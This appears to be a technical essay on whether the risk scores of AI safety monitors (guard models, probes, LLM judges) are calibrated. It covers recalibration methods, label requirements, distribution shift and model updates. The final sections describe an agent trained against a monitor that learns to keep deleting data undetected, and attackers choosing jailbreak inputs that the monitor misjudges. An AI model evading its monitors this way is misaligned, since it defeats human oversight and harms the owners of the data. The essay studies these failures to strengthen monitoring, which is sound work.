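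A monitor can classify well and still give poor probabilities. On prompts containing jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of harmful cases flagged) and precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful). With an F1 of 92.8%, at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more than the error rate to ECE, because confidence never exceeds 100%. Most of the 34.9% must therefore come from underconfidence, meaning verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied, unless the two figures were computed from different labels. On ordinary prompts, Liu and colleagues found overconfidence instead, with most of WildGuard's predictions above 90% confidence. If the direction of the error depends on the kind of prompt, a company can't correct a guard's scores by discounting them all by a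 fixed amount.

### Newer guards, probes and judges

The best recent average is only slightly lower. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an ECE of 8.75% for its own guard, LLaDA-Guard, on benchmarks it wasn't trained on, and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard estimates the probability of a text given that it is unsafe and given that it is safe, then applies the sigmoid function to the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities to get the score. By Bayes' rule, this score is the probability that the text is unsafe only if safe and unsafe texts are equally common. They were equally common in the guard's training data but are not in the running example.

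*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guards and six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. The guards averaged an ECE of 13% on benchmarks with no known overlap with their training data, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models. These are open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, so the result may not carry over to the strongest models of 2026. One comparison suggests that reasoning before the verdict lowers ECE. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 36.8%, and a version trained to reason step by step had 10.9%.

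Llama-3.1-8B also shows how an average over harmful and harmless items can hide poor calibration on one group. Its ECE was 3.0% on the harmful items and 73.0% on the harmless ones, because it flagged 85% of the harmless items, mostly with high confidence. In a setting like the running example, where almost 99% of cases are harmless, its ECE would be close to 73%.

Hu also asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For each of the six, this stated confidence had a lower ECE than the word probabilities, with values between 4.0% and 18.9%. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE but missed 54% of the harmful items. Its verdicts were right 68% of the time, so a model with the same verdicts that always answered "7" (70%) would have an ECE of only about 2%, yet its confidence would not show which verdicts were wrong. Word probabilities were better than stated confidence at identifying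 likely errors in all six models. But the service for gpt-5.4-mini, a newer reasoning model, hides word probabilities, so its users have only the stated confidence.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) also describes language models that grade other models' answers as systematically more confident than their accuracy warrants, and *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines the problem in 14 models. These studies usually measure how often a judge's grade is wrong, not how often an agent causes harm after a judge gives it a score of 0.10.

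Probes can be badly calibrated too. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to detect whether medical statements are correct. The probes were good at ranking correct statements above incorrect ones, but their expected calibration error averaged 34.1% over 16 combinations of language model and writing style. McKenzie and colleagues found that the calibration of their high-stakes probes varied by dataset and was particularly poor on mental-health conversations. Most of the prompted and fine-tuned language models they used for comparison were also relatively poorly calibrated.

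### What a balanced benchmark does to the scores

Hu balanced the items so that a model couldn't do well by flagging everything. This makes sense for comparing false alarms and misses, but it changes what each score means. Suppose the company builds a balanced test set from its 10,000 tasks by taking all 114 that ended in a deletion and a random 114 of the 9,886 harmless ones.

| Raw score | Harm frequency in all tasks | Harm frequency in the balanced set |
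|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The monitor's scores are too high or exactly right for the company's real tasks, but far too low for the balanced set. If the company recalibrated the monitor on the balanced set and used the new scores for all its tasks, it would expect about 1,560 deletions instead of 114. An ECE from a balanced benchmark measures how closely confidence matches accuracy when half the cases are harmful, so it can't establish that one in ten tasks scored 0.10 will involve a deletion.

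Selecting cases by their score doesn't cause this problem. The company can label all 100 tasks in the top group and only a random third of the middle group, because labelling fewer tasks at a given score doesn't bias the harm frequency measured there, as long as the tasks aren't chosen for their outcome.

### Better calibrated, worse at finding errors

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports measurements in which one score is better calibrated and a different one is better at ranking. The harm event is a wrong answer from an image classifier. One score combines the classifier's confidence with the entropy of its output. Another adds a third signal, the distance between the classifier's internal representation of an image and the average representation for the class it predicted. Both scores come from logistic regression, which applies the sigmoid to a weighted sum of the signals.

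On 10,000 test images, the three-signal score had a lower ECE than the simpler score (1.9% compared with 2.6%), but also a lower AUROC (0.881 compared with 0.924). The 5,000 images that each score rated most reliable included 34 errors for the three-signal score and 8 for the simpler one, so a user who chose the score with the lower ECE would have accepted about four times as many errors among those images.

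The loss in AUROC is more certain than the gap in ECE. Gogulapati attaches little weight to the ECE gap because the classifier made few errors and some of the bins used to compute ECE were sparse. The loss in AUROC, with a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049, is much larger than the variation expected from the choice of test images. Both differences come from a single training run, so another run might give a different result.

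### How recalibration works

Recalibration fits a function that converts each raw score into a corrected one, without changing the monitor. The labelled cases used to fit the function should be separate from those used to train the monitor and those used to test the correction. Otherwise the corrected scores will look better than they are.

**Binning**, the most direct method, groups labelled cases into bins by score and replaces each score with the share of harmful cases in its bin. It assumes that risk is roughly constant within a bin, and it requires enough harmful cases in every bin to estimate that share. Suppose the company labels 1,000 tasks at random. About 900 have the lowest score, and on average 0.9 of those end in a deletion. There is a 41% chance that none of them do, which would make the corrected score zero. Two deletions would make it 0.0022, more than twice the true frequency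 of 0.001.

**Isotonic regression** lets the data determine the bins. It assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. Among all functions that respect this condition, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the labelled cases. The usual algorithm is called pool adjacent violators. Suppose six cases have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and their outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The second case has a higher outcome than the third, which violates the condition, so the algorithm pools them and gives both the average, 1/2. This is still higher than the fourth outcome, 0, so that case joins the pool and the average becomes 1/3. No violations remain, and the corrected scores are

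$$0,\ \tfrac13,\ \tfrac13,\ \tfrac13,\ 1,\ 1$$

The example also shows that isotonic regression can overfit when there are few labelled cases. It gives the lowest case a probability of 0 based on a single outcome, and the top two a probability of 1 based on two outcomes. The method can fit any rising curve, so in a small sample it also fits chance variation.

**Platt scaling** fits a curve with only two parameters. It is usually applied to the unbounded number from which the score was computed. For a score s between 0 and 1, this can be the log-odds z = ln(s/(1 − s)), and the corrected score is

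$$g(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}$$

where a stretches or compresses the scores and b shifts them all up or down. The fit chooses a and b to minimise the log loss, which is the average of −ln(q), with q being the probability that the corrected score gave to what actually happened. The method assumes that the true log-odds of harm are a straight-line function of z.

Fitting to all 10,000 tasks in the running example gives a = 1.42 and b = −0.02, which changes scores of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.60 to 0.0014, 0.042 and 0.64. The corrected scores aren't exactly right, because the true log-odds don't lie on a straight line, but the ECE falls from 1.26% to 0.15%. The corrected scores sum to 114, the number of harmful tasks, because fitting b makes the mean score equal the base rate on the cases used for the fit. Fitting two parameters takes fewer labels than fitting a free curve, but a large sample doesn't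 help if hardly any of its cases are harmful.

**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by a single parameter, the temperature T, which is the same as Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. The fitted b in the running example happens to be close to zero, so a temperature of about 0.7 would do almost as well as the full Platt fit. But without b, a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 and no other score can cross it, so temperature scaling can't repair a guard that gives most harmless texts a score above 0.5.

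The most extreme temperature in Hu's experiment was 9.0, for Llama-3.1-8B. This temperature turns a score of 0.99 into 0.63 and a score of 0.001 into 0.32. These values suit a model whose verdicts are right only 54% of the time on a balanced set. A company where harm is rare couldn't use them, because even a text scored 0.001 would get a probability of about one third.

**Contextual calibration** needs no labels at all. It gives the guard a message without content, such as a single space, and treats any preference for "safe" or "unsafe" as bias. If the guard gives this blank message a score u, the method divides the odds of every other score by the odds of u:

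$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \bigg/ \frac{u}{1-u}$$

Contextual calibration assumes that a blank message should score 0.5 and that the same bias affects every other message. The first assumption is wrong for rare harms, where a blank message should score close to the base rate. WildGuard gives a message containing only a space a score of 0.005, so the method turns a score of 0.05 into 0.91.

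Temperature scaling and contextual calibration always preserve the order of the scores, as does Platt scaling when a is positive. Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order of two scores. So none of these methods can make a monitor much better at picking out dangerous cases. Binning can make it worse if a bin happens to contain more harm in the labelled sample than the bin above it.

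### What recalibration has achieved

Liu and colleagues applied temperature scaling and contextual calibration to all nine guards. For temperature scaling, they fitted T on one small benchmark of prompts and used that value on the others. The table shows the average ECE in per cent for some of the guards.

| Guard and task | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
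| Llama-Guard, prompts | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive), responses | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
| Llama-Guard2, responses | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| MD-Judge, responses | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

Most of the gains are small, and some corrections made calibration worse. Contextual calibration raised nearly all of WildGuard's scores, which helps only where nearly everything is harmful. It reduced WildGuard's ECE to 0.1% on HarmBench's requests, all of which are harmful, but increased it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation data. Liu and colleagues also tried batch calibration, which estimates the bias from a guard's average output on a batch of unlabelled cases. When the requests in a batch are harmful, this method treats their high average score as bias and lowers their scores. On one set of harmful requests, it increased Llama-Guard3's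 ECE from 7.6% to 24.9%.

Hu got much better results from temperature scaling, reducing ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 with one temperature per model. This is probably mainly because Hu fitted the temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, so both halves came from the same benchmarks. Hu didn't test how well a correction fitted in one setting works in another, which *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) investigates for language-model judges.

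Platt scaling lowered the medical probes' average ECE from 34.1% to 13.5%. Isotonic regression, which is more flexible, lowered it only to 23.4%, probably because it overfitted a small sample. Even after Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations had an ECE above 5%.

The monitor in *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) most resembles the one in the running example. It reads a tool-using agent's plan before the agent carries it out. The monitor then uses logistic regression to compute a risk score from nine features of the plan, such as its length and whether any step deletes something or can't be undone. Hossain and colleagues recalibrated this score with 60 labelled plans and tested it on 128 others.

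| Version | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Platt scaling | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.012 | 0.038 |

They use the Platt version because isotonic regression might overfit 60 cases. (Their text also credits Platt scaling with the lowest ECE, which their own table contradicts.)

The test is too small to confirm an ECE of 1.3%. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, the number of unsafe plans among 128 would vary by chance. With a Brier score of 0.041, the typical deviation is about 1.8 plans, or 1.4%, and spreading the plans over several bins usually increases the measured error. The ECEs of the two corrected versions are therefore indistinguishable from each other and from zero. The improvement over the raw score is probably real, but the plans were generated from nine templates, so they are less varied than 128 separate tasks would be, and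 103 of them (80%) were unsafe.

Other figures in the paper cast doubt on the measurement itself. When Hossain and colleagues used the calibrated score alone, with a threshold of 0.70, it caught 39 of the 103 unsafe plans. The other 64 must have scored below 0.70, so each adds more than 0.09 to the sum of squared errors. These plans alone would bring the Brier score above 0.045, but the paper reports 0.041. The stated sizes of the training, validation and test sets also add up to 491 plans, although the benchmark has 428. NEXUS is a clear example of the procedure, but its before-and-after figures aren't a reliable estimate of how recalibration would affect a monitor of rare harms.

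### How many labelled cases a rare harm needs

A company may want to show that tasks with a certain score almost never end in a deletion. Suppose it labels n independent tasks with that score and finds no deletion. If the true harm frequency were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the largest p for which that probability is still at least 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

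The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. To support a probability of 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 labelled tasks with no deletions. If an engineer spends five minutes on each log, the labelling takes 2,500 hours, more than the 1,710 hours it takes to repair all the deletions in the running example.

The same formula limits what existing tests can show. With 128 cases, as in NEXUS, the bound can't go below 2.3%, twice the base rate in the running example. With Hu's 1,400 items, it can't go below 0.2%, even if all of them had the same score and none were harmful.

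*SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) uses a more general version of the bound, due to Clopper and Pearson, to limit wrong clicks by agents that operate a computer screen. This version works for any number of observed errors. At 95% confidence, it is the highest error rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing so few errors. For n cases, the bound is about 3/n with no observed harms, 4.7/n with one and 7.8/n with three.

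This makes it hard to prove that a rate is low enough when it is only just low enough. If the true frequency is exactly 1 in 10,000, then 30,000 cases contain three harms on average, and the chance of finding none is only 5%. If three are found, the upper bound on the frequency is 2.6 in 10,000. Estimating a frequency of 1 in 10,000 to within about 50% takes roughly 15 observed harms, or around 150,000 cases.

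The number increases further if the company wants bounds for several scores to hold at once. A simple method is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of bounds. For three score groups, this raises each bound from 3/n to 4.1/n. Gogulapati allowed for 315 candidate rules this way, which raises the bound to 8.7/n. The formula also assumes independent cases. If a coding agent repeats the same routine task a thousand times, those thousand safe results may provide little more evidence than one.

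### What the labels measure

A recalibrated score predicts the label, so if the label comes from a judge, the score becomes the probability that the judge will assign the label "harmful", which may differ from the probability of harm in the world. In McKenzie and colleagues' work, most calibration curves show probes underestimating the stakes relative to the judge, GPT-4o, but the curves can't show whether the probes' scores are too low or the judge's ratings are too high.

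Even a good judge distorts the result when harms are rare. Suppose a language model, rather than the engineer, reads the agent's logs. It recognises 90% of real deletions and wrongly reports a deletion in 1% of harmless tasks.

| Raw score | True harm frequency | Frequency of the verdict "deletion" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0109 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0545 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.544 |
| All | 0.0114 | 0.0201 |

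The lowest score, 0.01, is ten times too high, but it looks almost perfectly calibrated against the judge's labels because 90 of the 98 deletions the judge reports in that group never happened. Recalibrating to these labels would preserve the error, and the company would expect 201 deletions instead of 114.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) addresses this bias with a second set of cases that both humans and the judge have labelled. From these cases one can estimate the judge's sensitivity, the share of true positives it recognises, and its specificity, the share of true negatives it recognises. If r is the rate of positive verdicts and θ the true rate, then

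$$r = \text{sensitivity}\cdot\theta + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\theta)$$

and solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{r + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the example this is (0.0201 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.0114, which is the true base rate.

However, the correction depends on knowing the specificity precisely. The formula gives 169 deletions if the company believes the specificity is 99.5% instead of 99%, and 58 if it believes 98.5%. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point, humans would have to label about 38,000 harmless cases. A judge can easily be run on millions of tasks, but measuring rare harms still requires many human labels.

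The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same at every score. This often fails if the judge and the monitor are similar models. Suppose neither can recognise a deletion hidden inside a long script. The monitor gives such tasks low scores and the judge labels them harmless, so the scores look correct in the calibration data. The correction can reveal the problem only if humans have checked enough low-scoring tasks separately.

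Human labels can be wrong as well. To check the benchmark's labels, Hu had two recent language models relabel 150 items under the original definitions. Judging by the reported agreement, each model differed from the existing labels on about 6% of them. That rate of disagreement matters little when half the items are harmful, but it is five times the base rate in the running example.

The problem is smaller when the harm leaves a physical or digital trace. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) train a model to predict whether a robot's next movement will cause a collision or another failure. Adding a penalty for miscalibration to the training objective reduces ECE by a factor of 3.5. The labels come from a simulator that registers collisions directly, so no judge has to interpret what happened. The score therefore estimates the probability of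 a collision in the simulator, and only tests on a real robot can show whether it is accurate there too.

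## Why a calibrated score can stop being calibrated in use

A score is calibrated for a particular population of tasks. The harm frequency at a given score is an average over that population, and it can differ in another population even if the monitor hasn't changed. Gopalan and Hu therefore define a predictor as calibrated under a given distribution of cases. The corrected monitor's scores of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.60 are the true harm frequencies for the company's 10,000 past tasks, but the company wants to use them on next month's tasks, where the frequencies may differ.

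A distribution shift is any difference between the cases used to calibrate a score and the cases it is later used on. *Shift Happens* (2021) sorts shifts by what changes and what stays the same. The base rate, the mix of inputs, or the relation between an input and its outcome can change.

### A different base rate

Suppose harm becomes more or less common, but harmful cases look the way harmful cases always did, and so do harmless ones. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) defines this as prior probability shift and lists "label shift" and "target shift" among its other names. It has an exact correction, which follows from Bayes' theorem. If π is the old base rate, the odds of harm at score s are

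$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid s)}{P(Y=0\mid s)} = \frac{P(s\mid Y=1)}{P(s\mid Y=0)} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first fraction on the right compares how often harmful and harmless cases get the score s. By assumption it is the same in the new population, so only the prior odds π/(1 − π) change. Writing the equation again for the new base rate π′ and dividing one by the other gives the corrected score s′:

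$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A score of 0.9 calibrated on balanced data, where half the cases are harmful, means odds of 9. The prior odds in that data are 1, so the score multiplies the odds of harm by 9. If harm occurs in only 1 of 1,000 cases in use, the new prior odds are 1/999, so the corrected odds are 9/999 and the probability is 9/1,008, or about 0.9%. A count gives the same answer. If 9% of harmful cases and 1% of harmless ones get this score, then among a million cases, 90 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones get it, and 90 out of 10,080 is about 0.9%.

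The correction also works for the balanced test set that the company built from its own tasks, where the harm frequencies were 0.08, 0.82 and 0.99. Multiplying their odds by 114/9,886, the prior odds among all tasks, and converting back to probabilities gives 0.001, 0.05 and 0.60. The assumption holds here because the company drew the harmless tasks at random, so they resemble harmless tasks in general. Developers create the same shift when they rebalance training data. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does not report calibration error for its probes because oversampling the rarer class or giving it more weight had shifted their output scale.

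The correction does not remove an error in the original score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the error stays the same size in log-odds but may grow or shrink in probability. Suppose the score of 0.9 should have been 0.8 on the balanced data. The estimate of expected harm was then 12.5% too high. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the corrected score is 0.0089 and the true probability is 0.0040, so the estimate is more than twice what it should be. A small miscalibration on a balanced benchmark can therefore become a large relative error when harm is rare.

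The company also needs to know the new base rate. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that averaging the old scores doesn't give it, because those scores still reflect the old rate. If deletions double to 228 in 10,000 tasks, the corrected monitor's scores sum to only about 151. The company can get a better estimate from the alarm rate. If it flags only tasks scoring 0.60, it flags 52.6% of harmful tasks and 0.4% of harmless ones. After the doubling, about 160 tasks in 10,000 get that score, and the formula that corrected a judge's verdicts for their known error rates turns this into a base rate of 2.3%, without any new labels. Lipton and colleagues proposed a general version of this method in 2018. Other methods use the probabilities themselves, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that classifiers' probabilities are often overconfident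 and need calibrating first.

All of this assumes that new harmful cases resemble the old ones. *VX-One* (2026), a study of monitors for network traffic, describes a day when this assumption failed because the traffic included port scans, a kind of attack absent from the training data. The study concludes that no estimate based on the monitor's probabilities could account for the new class without fresh labels.

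### A different mix of inputs

A score can lose calibration through covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but each kind of input stays as dangerous as before. A monitor that gave every input x its exact probability of harm, p*(x), would stay calibrated because p* hasn't changed. But most calibrated scores give the same value to inputs with different risks, and the average risk of those inputs changes with the mix.

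In the group with a score of 0.05, 300 tasks touch production databases (deletion rate 0.13) and 600 touch only test folders (0.01). If 600 tasks touch production databases next month and 300 touch only test folders, the group will contain about 78 + 3 = 81 deletions, a frequency of 0.09. That is above the blocking threshold of 0.067, so the company would save 315 hours by blocking the group. But if it still relies on the score of 0.05, it will let the tasks run.

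The company can correct this using only its old labels. It weights each labelled task by its group's new share divided by its old share, which is 2 for production tasks and 0.5 for test-folder tasks. The weighted frequency is (39 × 2 + 6 × 0.5)/900 = 0.09. Multicalibrated scores of 0.13 and 0.01 wouldn't need this correction, because they stay right however the two groups are mixed.

Both remedies work only if someone has identified the relevant groups and the old data contain enough of each. Reweighting can't help with a kind of task that is absent from the old data. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) tests probes on inputs their training didn't cover. These probes predict whether a language model will solve a problem, so they aren't safety monitors. Probes trained on English problems still ranked many problems usefully in other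 languages, but their ECE and Brier scores became much worse, and the same score corresponded to different success rates in different languages. Spreading the same number of labels over several languages brought the scores closer to the observed frequencies.

### A different relation between input and harm

Sometimes the same input becomes more dangerous. Suppose the company moves its only copy of some customer records into a folder that used to hold temporary files. The agent gets the same instruction, issues the same clean-up command and receives the same score, but the command now destroys those records. A change in the rules can have the same effect, for instance if the company starts to require permission for deletions it used to allow.

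Reweighting can't correct for such a change, because a weighted average lies between the values it averages. If the deletion rate on production databases rises from 0.13 to 0.30, no weighting of the old rates, 0.13 and 0.01, can produce 0.30, so someone has to label new cases.

The three kinds of shift can look much the same at a single score.

| Change | New harm frequency at score 0.05 | New frequencies at 0.001 and 0.60 | Repair |
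|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate doubles | 0.096 | 0.002 and 0.75 | Multiply all odds by 2.02 |
| Production tasks rise from a third to two thirds of the group | 0.090 | Unchanged | Reweight the old labels |
| Deletion rate on production tasks rises to 0.30 | 0.107 | Unchanged | Label new cases |

A company that saw only the rise at 0.05 might apply the base-rate correction in all three cases, and in two of them the correction would miscalibrate the other groups' scores. The company can detect a change of base rate by comparing several scores, because the odds should then rise by the same factor at every score. It can tell the other two cases apart by checking each database type separately. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) takes this approach to loan defaults, treating a changed default rate as one possible cause of miscalibration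 over time and testing whether the observed errors fit it.

### Updates to the monitored model

A probe can lose its calibration even if the prompts, their labels and the base rate all stay the same, because the activations it reads change when the developer updates the model.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four tasks on two open models, froze the probes and ran them on updated versions of the models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases, whichever type was used. Fine-tuning with small added sets of weights did so in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for personal information degraded most and those for refusals least. Newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the updated models still represented the relevant distinction, but the old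 probes no longer matched how the models represented it.

AUROC measures only ranking, so Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested thresholds. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold unchanged when they replaced the model with a later version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons, which were mostly between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. In nine other comparisons, between successive instruction-tuned versions or training stages, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The two sets also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in results. All the models were open and had at most 9 billion parameters.

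The two most extreme cases show how little AUROC reveals.

| Mistral-7B update | False-alarm rate | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0.1 base to instruct | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | About 1% to less than 0.1% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

Shire and Kim didn't measure calibration, but their rates can be used to calculate the probability of harm after an alarm. Before the first update, a harmful prompt was 39 times as likely as a harmless one to set off the alarm. Afterwards, it was only about 5 times as likely. With the running example's base rate of 1.14%, the probability of harm after an alarm would drop from 31% to 6%. The company might not realize that the update caused the extra alarms. If it used the old error rates to infer the base rate from the new number of alarms, it would conclude that 38% of its tasks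 were harmful.

A repair can restore a monitor's ranking without restoring the false-alarm rate at its threshold. Duan used unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the updated activations back to the old ones. In all 111 cases that needed repair, the map recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. Shire and Kim tried two such maps. With one, the false-alarm rate stayed off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases they tested.

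Setting a new threshold worked better. Running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing the threshold that flagged 1% of them brought the average false-alarm rate on other harmless prompts to within 2% of its target. This needs no new labels, but it can't restore the probability that a flagged prompt is harmful, because that also depends on how many harmful prompts the updated probe flags. After the first update in the table, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 39.6% originally.

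### Choosing the action with the lowest score

A company can also shift the population itself, simply by using the scores to choose. Whether this spoils them depends on a distinction between unbiased and calibrated scores. Let R be the true risk of an action and S its score. The score is unbiased if it is right on average among actions with the same true risk, and calibrated if the true risk is right on average among actions with the same score:

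$$\text{unbiased: } E[S \mid R=r] = r \qquad\qquad \text{calibrated: } E[R \mid S=s] = s$$

Suppose the agent proposes ten ways of doing a task, each with a 0.05 risk of causing a deletion. The monitor gives each one a score of 0 or 0.10 with equal chance. These scores are unbiased, since they average 0.05. If the company picks the action with the lowest score, that score is 0 unless all ten are 0.10, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. The chosen action still carries a risk of 0.05. Over 1,000 such tasks, the company would forecast about 0.1 deletions and get about 50.

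The scores in this example aren't calibrated, because actions scored 0 and actions scored 0.10 both have a risk of 0.05. A calibrated monitor would give 0.05 to all of them. Conversely, calibrated scores are usually biased. For example, the corrected monitor gives 0.05 to production tasks whose risk is 0.13. Random errors make unbiased scores vary more than the true risks, while calibrated scores vary less because each is an average over several risks. A score can be both unbiased and calibrated only if it always equals the true risk.

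Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analyse the same effect for decision makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value. The proof is short, and works for risks with the signs reversed. Let a be the action with the lowest score and b the one with the lowest true risk. Then

$$S_a - R_a \;\le\; S_a - R_b \;\le\; S_b - R_b$$

The first step holds because a is at least as risky as b, and the second because a has the lower score. If the scores are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the average score of the chosen action is at most its average risk. The average score is lower than the average risk if errors sometimes affect the choice.

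Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simulations. With equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the chosen option's value falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error if there are three options, and by 1.54 if there are ten. Real differences between the options reduce the shortfall. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of the 0.22 in their original paper. Errors that the options share also reduce it, because an error that lowers every score equally doesn't favour any option.

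A wrong forecast doesn't always lead to a bad choice. In the example with ten equally risky actions, the company wrongly expected almost no harm from the action it chose, but none of the others was less risky. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that, for experiments, the best correction depends on whether the aim is to value the selected option accurately or to avoid selecting the wrong one.

### Why Bayesian estimates escape

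Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence. The decision maker starts from a prior, a distribution of how the true values vary, and combines it with a model of the errors. The new estimate is the posterior mean, which for risks is the average true risk given all the scores:

$$M_i = E[R_i \mid S_1, \dots, S_n]$$

The scores determine the company's choice of action, a, so the choice adds no information once the scores are known. The average risk of the chosen action, given the scores, is therefore exactly M_a. This is true for every possible set of scores, so it is also true on average over all of them.

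If both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions, with the options independent of one another, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the score and the prior mean m:

$$M = wS + (1-w)m, \qquad w = \frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of true values} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

The noisier the scores, the more the formula pulls them towards m. Suppose half of all actions have a risk of 0.03 and half have 0.09, and the monitor's score is 0.03 too high or too low with equal probability. The formula is exact here, even though the distributions aren't normal. m is 0.06, and w is 1/2 because the risks and the errors have the same variance. Scores of 0, 0.06 and 0.12 become 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09, and these estimates are calibrated.

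This correction assumes that the prior matches the real spread of risks, that the error model is right, and that the estimate uses everything that influenced the choice. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the distributions should come from. A hierarchical model partly addresses this by learning the prior from many past options. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a hierarchical model for experiments, which pulls some estimates further towards the common mean than others. But if next month's actions are riskier than past ones, the learned prior will be wrong, just as an old base rate would be.

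Calibrating each score separately isn't enough when the other scores also carry information about the chosen action, so the estimate has to use all of them. This requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose the ten actions proposed for one task always share the same risk, 0.03 for easy tasks and 0.09 for hard ones. The estimates of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09 are still calibrated over all actions. On a hard task, however, the raw scores are 0.06 or 0.12, and the lowest of ten is almost certainly 0.06. The company then estimates the risk at 0.06 when it is actually 0.09. On easy tasks, the lowest estimate is almost always 0.03, which is correct. If both types of task are equally common, the company expects an average risk of 0.045 from its chosen actions, but the actual average is 0.06.

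### When the score changes the outcome

Training an agent to get low scores is also a form of selection, because it tries many changes to the agent and keeps those that lower the score, whether they reduce harm or only exploit the monitor's errors. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes a corresponding effect in optimisation from data, where a decision that minimises an estimated loss tends to have a true loss above the estimate.

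Suppose the company trains its agent against the corrected monitor until the 100 tasks that used to score 0.60 score 0.001. Of the 60 harmful tasks, the agent has stopped deleting data in 30, but in the other 30 it still deletes data through a script that the monitor doesn't recognise. The lowest-scoring group now has 9,100 tasks and 39 deletions, whereas a score of 0.001 implies about 9.

People who want a harmful request to pass have the same incentive, so they look for inputs on which the monitor is wrong. The harmful cases they produce therefore no longer resemble those in the calibration data. Guard models have large calibration errors on jailbreak prompts, which fits this pattern. Good calibration on ordinary traffic doesn't limit how risky a low-scoring input can be when someone chose it to get past the monitor.

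Acting on alarms changes outcomes too. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction in 2020 for predictions that influence what they predict. Suppose engineers take precautions on every task with a score above 0.30, and these reduce the deletion rate in the top group from 0.60 to 0.15. The group's score of 0.60 is now four times the observed rate. If the company recalibrates it to 0.15, the engineers stop taking precautions and the rate returns to 0.60. No score for this group is correct with a cut-off of 0.30, because any score above it leads to a rate of 0.15 and any other score leads to a rate of 0.60. If the cut-off were 0.067, a score of 0.15 would remain correct because the engineers would continue taking precautions after the recalibration.

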